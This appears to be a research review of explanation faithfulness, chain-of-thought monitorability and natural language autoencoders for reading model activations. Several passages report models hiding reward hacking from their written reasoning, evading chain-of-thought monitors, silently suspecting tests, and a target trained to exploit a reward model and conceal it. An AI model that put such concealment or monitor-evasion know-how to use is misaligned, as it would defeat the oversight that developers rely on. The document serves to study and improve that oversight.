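If the answer stays the same after the edit, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have computed the answer before writing any reasoning, recomputed it from the question, or detected the mistake and corrected it without any mention of it in the text. The written steps may have been enough to produce the answer even though the model had another way to reach it, as with the two French instructions. Several of the measures that Zaman and Srivastava found unreliable are based on such edits.

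In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Martin Tutek and colleagues trained a model to forget the information in one written reasoning step and found that its answer often changed. Sun distinguishes this parametric faithfulness, which concerns what the model has stored in its weights, from contextual faithfulness, which concerns the text in its context.

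Suppose a model's written reasoning is "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin." Deleting the first sentence may not change the answer, because the fact is still stored in the model's weights. Unlearning, which aims to remove the fact from the weights, should change the answer if the fact was needed. But the answer would also change if the model used the fact internally without using the written sentence. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge, so if the answer changes, researchers need to check that the model can still answer other questions about Texas.

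Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with attribution graphs of its computation. The two matched on an easy square root. A harder problem was to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down. When the user suggested that the answer was 4, the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from 4 to find a cosine that would fit. Without the suggestion, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed only a guess.

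These cases are more informative than a failed hint test because they show where the false step came from. But they are individual examples, and the graphs come from a transcoder that has its own errors.

### Predicting the answers to related questions

Mayne and colleagues test a model's explanations by measuring how much they help an observer predict its answers to similar questions. An explanation that reveals the model's criteria should improve those predictions.

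The researchers took records from seven public datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and turned each record into a yes-or-no question. A model answered each question and explained its answer, with the explanation randomly placed before or after the answer. For most datasets, the researchers then picked another real record that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain. Five other language models saw the original question and answer and predicted the first model's answer to the new question, once with the explanation and once without it.

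The score, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 percent. This is a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is about 35 percent. Explanations improved accuracy for all 18 models tested, with NSGs from 11 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 percent for a small Gemma 3 model. Among the leading commercial models, larger ones did not consistently have higher NSGs.

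Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6 percent, but an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have scored 77.8 percent.

#### Where the explanations failed

The average score was 6 percent on moral dilemmas, compared with 43 percent on diabetes. One Gemma model scored −30 percent, so its explanations made the predictions considerably worse.

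In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so the stated principle cannot explain both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 6 to 15 percent of cases. Some of those predictions might have been wrong without the explanation too, so the figure probably overstates how often explanations cause errors.

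In the income questions, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their race, sex or age did not. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used complicated evidence than being open about sensitive evidence. This interpretation fits the moral dilemmas less well, since social values slightly raised the rate of misleading explanations there.

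#### Could another model have supplied the explanation?

An explanation might help only because it sounds sensible. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
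| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The borrowed explanations produced 88 to 95 percent of the benefit, so most of the reported gain is not evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves.

The borrowed explanations may have worked because different models use similar criteria. If two models both diagnose heart disease mainly from chest pain, one's explanation will be fairly accurate for the other. But part of the benefit may have come from the explanations making the original answer sound firm. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the answer to change in 17 to 39 percent of the cases where it stayed the same, compared with 12 to 20 percent with one. Any confident text might have had some of this effect, even without giving the model's real reasons. A control explanation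 that restated the answer confidently but named no criteria would help separate these two causes.

The remaining difference of about 2 to 4 points is better evidence of self-knowledge. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude also cited her salary, age and education. When the researchers changed her details to show more education and a longer tenure, all five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer using its own explanation, but got it wrong using Claude's.

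Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from the model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because each borrowed explanation came from a model explaining its own answer to one question. A model that had studied thousands of GPT-5.2's answers might have explained them better.

Felix Binder and colleagues gave the outside model that advantage in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own responses, such as the second character, and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same record of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for GPT-4o. This is better evidence of privileged access, though the self-prediction advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

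Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether Claude can detect changes to its own internal activations. Researchers added the activation pattern for a concept and asked Claude whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. A second Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), found that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, while much more processing happens automatically. If this is right, asking a model for a better explanation will not reveal everything that affected its answer.

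### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Fazl Barez and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that people should not treat a model's written reasoning as an account of how the model works. A transformer processes information along many paths at once, while a text presents one step after another. Models also correct mistakes without mentioning them and reach answers in ways their written reasoning omits. The results from hints, edits and attribution graphs support this position.

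The best reply is that a transformer has to write down intermediate results and read them back to solve difficult problems that take many sequential steps. Information passes through a fixed number of layers before the model writes each token, and results from the last layers can return to the first layers only through that token. A model with 32 layers therefore cannot carry out 1,000 steps internally if each depends on the one before.

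In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two roles that a chain of thought can play. It can rationalise an answer that the model could have reached without it, or it can be part of the computation. When the researchers made a harmful task hard enough to require written reasoning, models struggled to hide what they were doing and succeeded only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions written by people.

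The reply shows that some of the text must matter, but not that the text is a complete explanation. A model may need to write down every step of a calculation but not why it chose that calculation. The words could also carry information in a way that readers would misunderstand. Barez and colleagues are therefore right that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation by default. But when a model demonstrably cannot solve a problem without writing, the intermediate results are good evidence of how it reached the answer.

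A model's written reasoning can be useful for safety even if it omits much else, as long as it reveals harmful plans. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers monitor this reasoning for signs of an intention to misbehave, alongside other methods, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go undetected. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the chain of thought caught more misbehaviour than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

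### Unwritten reasoning in 2026 models

The argument from difficulty supports monitoring only while models need to write out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

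OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade the monitors. Overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI has seen no evidence of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, but more tasks fit that description as models get better at working without written steps.

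*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models that predicted text better after their initial training (those with lower perplexity) also reasoned better without a chain of thought. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over the content of its written reasoning. The study treats unwritten reasoning and this control as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

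draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. With 32 layers and four passes, it could carry out 128 steps in sequence, which would weaken the argument that long calculations have to appear in the text.

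The UK AI Security Institute sees a similar trend in its pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. But the decline does not follow release dates exactly. In October 2026, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its chain of thought than any current model, according to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Nobody had noticed when it came out because the benchmark for measuring this control did not yet exist.

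#### Training on the reasoning itself

Developers can also make reasoning less informative by rewarding or penalising its content. Cheng quotes an analysis of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, from Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. The analysis was based on a small training run that was not part of any released model. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent. In a comparable run where training did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

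Training can also work in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $c$ and output $y$, one can write the information that the reasoning provides as

$$I(c;y\mid x)=H(y\mid x)-H(y\mid x,c)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the output. If a response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the reasoning always allows a reader to predict which it will be with 90 percent confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has provided 0.53 bits.

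The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative. In other models, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the answer. But like Mayne and colleagues' test, it measures predictive value. A chain of thought that stated an unsafe answer in advance would score well even if it left out the hint that caused that answer.

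Finding such omissions requires evidence beyond the model's own account. Lindsey argues that the decline in monitorability makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this for Claude Opus 4.6. Sentences decoded from the model's activations indicated that it sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so.

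## Turning internal activations into sentences

Anthropic decoded the sentences from Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into English. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar one at about the same time. People have to label the features from a sparse autoencoder and trace the connections in an attribution graph, whereas anyone can read the text an NLA produces. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the research paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warns that the text contains many false claims.

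### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into four or five short passages of text. Its prompt asks for a description and contains a special token, and the activation replaces that token's vector. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the passages alone. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear transformation turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

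If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through the words it samples. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

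Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\left[\|h-\bar h\|_2^2\right]}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned this average would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the mean squared distance of activations from $\bar h$ is 0.5 and the mean squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in Anthropic's paper reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

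The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Anthropic prevents this in two ways. First, before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to compute the activations from the summaries. This warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Second, during reinforcement learning, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the verbalizer's word probabilities close to what they were after the warm start.

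Readable text could still carry a private code between the two models. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their passages. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle takes one or more activations and a question about them, and writes an answer instead of a free description. Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in *Activation Oracles* (2025). The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. Training it requires questions whose answers researchers already know, such as what a hidden system prompt contained, whereas an NLA can learn from any text.

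In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers insert an activation into an oracle and ask whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. They then compare the logits of the two words. Since an oracle may favour whichever option came last, they ask the question in both orders and average the results.

Asking an oracle a question lets researchers look for one property, but the oracle can base its answer on the question instead of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. They consider an unprompted description better evidence because the verbalizer has no question to draw on. An oracle may also fail to report information that the activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) treats reporting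 such information as a separate ability and studies fine-tuned oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts.

Reading activations is worthwhile only if it reveals more than simpler methods do. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles*, a Qwen model described the film *Her* and got 3 of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were wrong. Asking the model follow-up questions about its own statements worked about as well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests more systematically for invented answers, for example by checking whether an oracle can recover the numbers in an equation from the activations.

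### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

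The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results. They then added this difference to the activation at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

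When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

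Since the edit introduced the word "mouse", the intervention might have made that word more likely, whatever the model had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions, replacing the reward for even numbers with a penalty, and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activation had less effect. This is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

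### Leads for investigators

Descriptions can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts entirely in English. One such prompt mentioned vodka, which looked like the cause, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

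The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. Only retraining without those examples could prove that they caused the behaviour, but the descriptions had helped the researchers find a real fault in the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an auditing exercise. Other researchers had trained the target, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to exploit flaws in a reward model (which scores responses during training) and to hide that it was doing so. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover this. Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the target's training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably done. The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the data. Sparse autoencoders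 did not reliably help in either case.

The NLA added nothing when agents could search only the documents from the target's initial training, which described the flaws, because searching already worked well. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. Results depended on the layer as well. An NLA for a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the reward model that explained them, and someone auditing a real model would not know in advance which layer to read.

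### How many claims are false

To measure errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and compare them with the text that the activations came from. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64 percent of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about other details. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

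The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. Recurring claims about the text were more often true, but nobody knows whether the same holds for claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) investigated why false claims remain after training. Dingeto took an NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, changed one specific claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The change made a detectable difference for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, since the method often missed information known to be in the activation. But reconstruction also still worked after paraphrasing and became much worse when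 the content words were masked, which suggests that it depends mostly on the general subject.

### Training that starts from false descriptions

Because of the warm start, an NLA's claims could come from Claude's summaries rather than from the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained one NLA normally and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. A stronger Claude model then checked both NLAs' claims against the source text.

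| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning removed nearly all of the difference in reconstruction between the two systems, but it reduced false claims very little and made the normal NLA less accurate. The two systems looked almost equally good by FVE, although one made about eleven times as many plausible claims.

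The false summaries still contained some information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it invented everything else, and the activation came from that last word. Another NLA, trained on only the final paragraph of normal summaries, which concerns the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words may therefore account for most of the FVE obtained with the false summaries.

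The training did remove some kinds of error. When the researchers ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer soon stopped writing it. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so training may not remove it.

This small experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. The results may not hold for larger systems. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more accurate claims even though its FVE is only 0.61, which also suggests that FVE is a poor guide to accuracy across different models.

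### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the right activation. They imagine a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the remark about bad news could be true, false or missing without affecting the score. If the remark does improve the score, it does so by bringing the reconstruction closer to the activation, which a false remark could also do.

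In the editing experiments, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" changed the reconstruction enough to alter the model's answers, so words about a state's role can affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that the new word merely picked out a different activation. The researchers learned what the state did by observing the model's answers, and could not have learned it from the reconstruction score (FVE). Šekrst and Geld are right. The experiments are good evidence for the descriptions that the researchers edited, but they don't show that a high FVE is evidence for the other descriptions.

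In one of Anthropic's experiments, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which seems to show that the score rewards truth. However, deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that this pattern would also appear if the score rewards closeness, because true claims are usually the closest. All of the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's processing. The false start supports their view more directly, because an NLA that made almost no true claims still reconstructed well.

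Denamganaï proves a related point. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that exchanges words, for example by swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor reverses it, the reconstruction is unchanged:

$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV})=\mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV}$$

A complete swap of word meanings leaves every reconstruction score the same, but a person reading the text would wrongly conclude that the model is planning to write "mouse" when it is planning "rabbit". Reconstruction scores therefore cannot guarantee that readers will understand the descriptions correctly. The warm start makes a complete swap unlikely in practice, but in small synthetic models where Dingeto knew the true content, standard training produced some private codes in all five runs.

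Šekrst and Geld also question what a successful intervention proves. After the edit about rewards, the model may have responded much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The state would then influence the choice without being a "belief" about rewards. This distinction matters a great deal for judging whether the model was knowingly deceiving its grader, but little for judging whether the reward formula affected the answer.

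#### When nobody knows the right answer

Anthropic advises treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. According to Šekrst and Geld, no such check is available for the cases that matter most, such as hidden goals and unspoken suspicion of being tested. People could check the explanation for the Russian replies against readable training data, and the auditing exercise had a planted answer, but a suspicion of being tested leaves no comparable record.

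Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to check this indirectly. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware of being tested if any of the descriptions referred to a test. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Rates tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Rates also rose when they strengthened internal representations of being tested and fell when they weakened them.

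Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would have behaved in the same way. This is a fair objection to calling the state a belief, but their claim that no check is available goes too far. Describing the model as suspicious implies that it would act differently without the suspicion. Even if researchers can't observe what the model believes, they can remove the state and see whether the model acts differently, as they did with the reward.

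### Tests of what a reader can learn

Denamganaï measured directly whether descriptions help readers tell true accounts from false ones. A Qwen model processed 96 logged conversations between people and ChatGPT, and an NLA described its activations. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts of what happened, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. Another language model, acting as judge, read the NLA's description of one activation from near the end of the conversation and chose among the accounts.

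Some false versions are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï compared each score with the judge's score when it received a description from the wrong conversation. With the right description the judge scored 0.615, and with the wrong one 0.563. The description therefore provided

$$\frac{0.615-0.563}{1-0.563}\approx 12\%$$

of the possible improvement. For a Gemma model it provided about 26 percent. Reading the conversation itself provided more than 99 percent. The descriptions were much better at showing which of several conversations an activation came from, where the judge scored 0.857. This is close to the distinction that Šekrst and Geld draw, although the false accounts here concerned the conversation and not the model's reasoning.

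An activation oracle did no better for Gemma, scoring 19 percent. But Denamganaï prompted it only with "Describe this text." and mostly used a layer it wasn't trained on, so the result may understate what oracles can do.

Readers can check claims about a conversation's content by reading the conversation, so an NLA would be more valuable if it revealed things that the conversation cannot. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether the descriptions showed that a hint had caused the Qwen model's answer. A simple linear classifier could find this information in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint and provided at most 8 percent of the possible improvement.

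Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, got a more favourable result on another kind of hidden information. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge an author's age, an author's native language and when a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The activations evidently contained knowledge that the model did not use when it answered from the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model may need the descriptions less.

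They also found that more training can make an NLA less useful. Every score rose steeply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind the model's answers to math problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. The training had probably replaced useful information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

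### Proposed repairs

Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizer reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, together with a weighted summary of activations from earlier tokens. For the last 50 rounds of training, a language model also rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones, which made the claims considerably more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, because vague claims are rarely wrong. The changes improved most scores, but not the one for detecting whether a misleading hint had caused an error.

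They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite research in which several activation-reading methods, including NLAs, predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than reading the transcript did. Denamganaï's classifier shows that activations can contain at least some of this information, so the failure may be partly due to the verbalizer.

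NLAs also require a lot of compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that describes the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. Averaging helps when the information is spread over a passage, as when a model invents a record, but dilutes information that appears at a single token.

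Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used NLAs to find out what fine-tuning had changed in models trained to conceal a secret word. They used the NLAs to describe the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

Šekrst and Geld propose checking each claim separately. A program would edit a claim about a state's role and test whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the program marks the claim as unverified. If it does, researchers use the difference to steer the model, as in the rhyme experiment, and test whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. Šekrst and Geld also want reports to separate claims about a state's role from text that only identifies the activation, and to include the rate of false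 claims. The check would keep people from relying on unsupported claims, but if Dingeto's 2 percent is roughly right, it would leave most specific claims unverified.

Dingeto's method, RECAP, instead changes the model under study. It adds a term to the model's training objective so that a simple classifier can read chosen content from the activations. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44 percent of a new NLA's claims about which of the chosen words occurred in the text were then true, compared with 6 percent without RECAP. A separate classifier could check these claims, and ranked a true one above a false one about 96 percent of the time. But developers have to choose the content in advance and train the model for it. The classifier also shows only what the activation stores. When Dingeto changed that activation, the model's behaviour hardly changed, so a claim could pass this check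 and still describe something the model does not use.

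## Whether explanations help the people who use them

People use explanations for tasks such as deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer or finding a fault in the training data. An explanation is useful if they do the task better with it than without. Usefulness therefore depends on the reader, the task and the other information available, unlike faithfulness, which depends only on the explanation and the model.

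A faithful explanation can be useless. A complete record of the arithmetic a model uses to generate one token would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could work through it in a lifetime.

An unfaithful explanation can also help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from ChatGPT with links to web pages that another system, Perplexity, had found. The pages had played no part in producing the answers, so anyone who took them for ChatGPT's sources was mistaken. But the pages were relevant and mostly accurate, and people made fewer mistakes when they had the links.

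### Three levels of evaluation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017):

- **Application-grounded:** real users do their real work with the explanation. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without it.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task, such as guessing which of two words GPT-2 had more likely predicted.
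- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and researchers use a proxy such as comprehensiveness or reconstruction error.

For most methods of explaining generative models, the only evidence that they help people comes from proxy measures. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found that NLP researchers rarely ran tests on real tasks, which take a long time and apply to only one use. Many newer methods also lack such tests. ContextCite, AttnLRP and MUCS were evaluated by deleting inputs or retraining models, not by watching people use the scores.

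Language models are a cheap substitute for human participants, and Mayne and colleagues used them as the observers in their test of self-explanations. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared simulated users with published results from a human study. The best simulation was off by 22.5 percentage points on how often people relied on the AI. It was off by 8.3 points on how reliance differed between subjects such as law and mathematics. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would have given an error of about 3.5 points on that second measure. An explanation that helps a language model make predictions may therefore not help a person.

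### Relying on right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues ran one of the larger controlled experiments, with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional model called Theta. They did not know that Theta was right half the time. The response came with an explanation, sources, both or neither.

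The first two columns of figures show how often participants gave the correct answer. The last two combine these rates for a model that is right 50 or 90 percent of the time, assuming people would rely on both models in the same way.

| Response | Model right | Model wrong | Overall, 50% model | Overall, 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
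| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. This is unsurprising, because the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why a given option was correct, even when it was wrong. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Which type of response helps most depends on the model's accuracy. Sources alone help more than an explanation alone only if the model is right less than about 75 percent of the time. When the model is very accurate, people's overall accuracy is a poor measure of an explanation. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, an explanation that persuaded people to accept every answer would make them 90 percent accurate, higher than any row in the table, but they would never catch an error. Studies of usefulness therefore need to report people's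 accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

Most participants, 189 of 308, never clicked a link to a source. When the model was wrong, people gave the correct answer 37 percent of the time if they clicked and 24 percent of the time if they had links but did not click. More careful people may have clicked more often, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Sources also made people more confident in their answers when the model was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, even though more than two-thirds of those answers were incorrect.

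Visible contradictions may also make people more cautious. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it did not. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so the difference may partly come from the questions themselves. People agreed 73 percent of the time when they saw no explanation, so the contradictions may have done little more than cancel the explanations' persuasive effect.

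Schneider wants users to be able to ask follow-up questions. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues encouraged 16 people to question ChatGPT further, but the participants changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

#### When people know something the model does not

Better explanations cannot supply information that the model never had. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested what happens when only the person has that information. In the study, 752 people predicted which job candidates an employer had hired, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first 20 rounds, both the participants and the model received ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also received a rating for personality fit, which mattered most for the outcome, and were told that the model did not have it.

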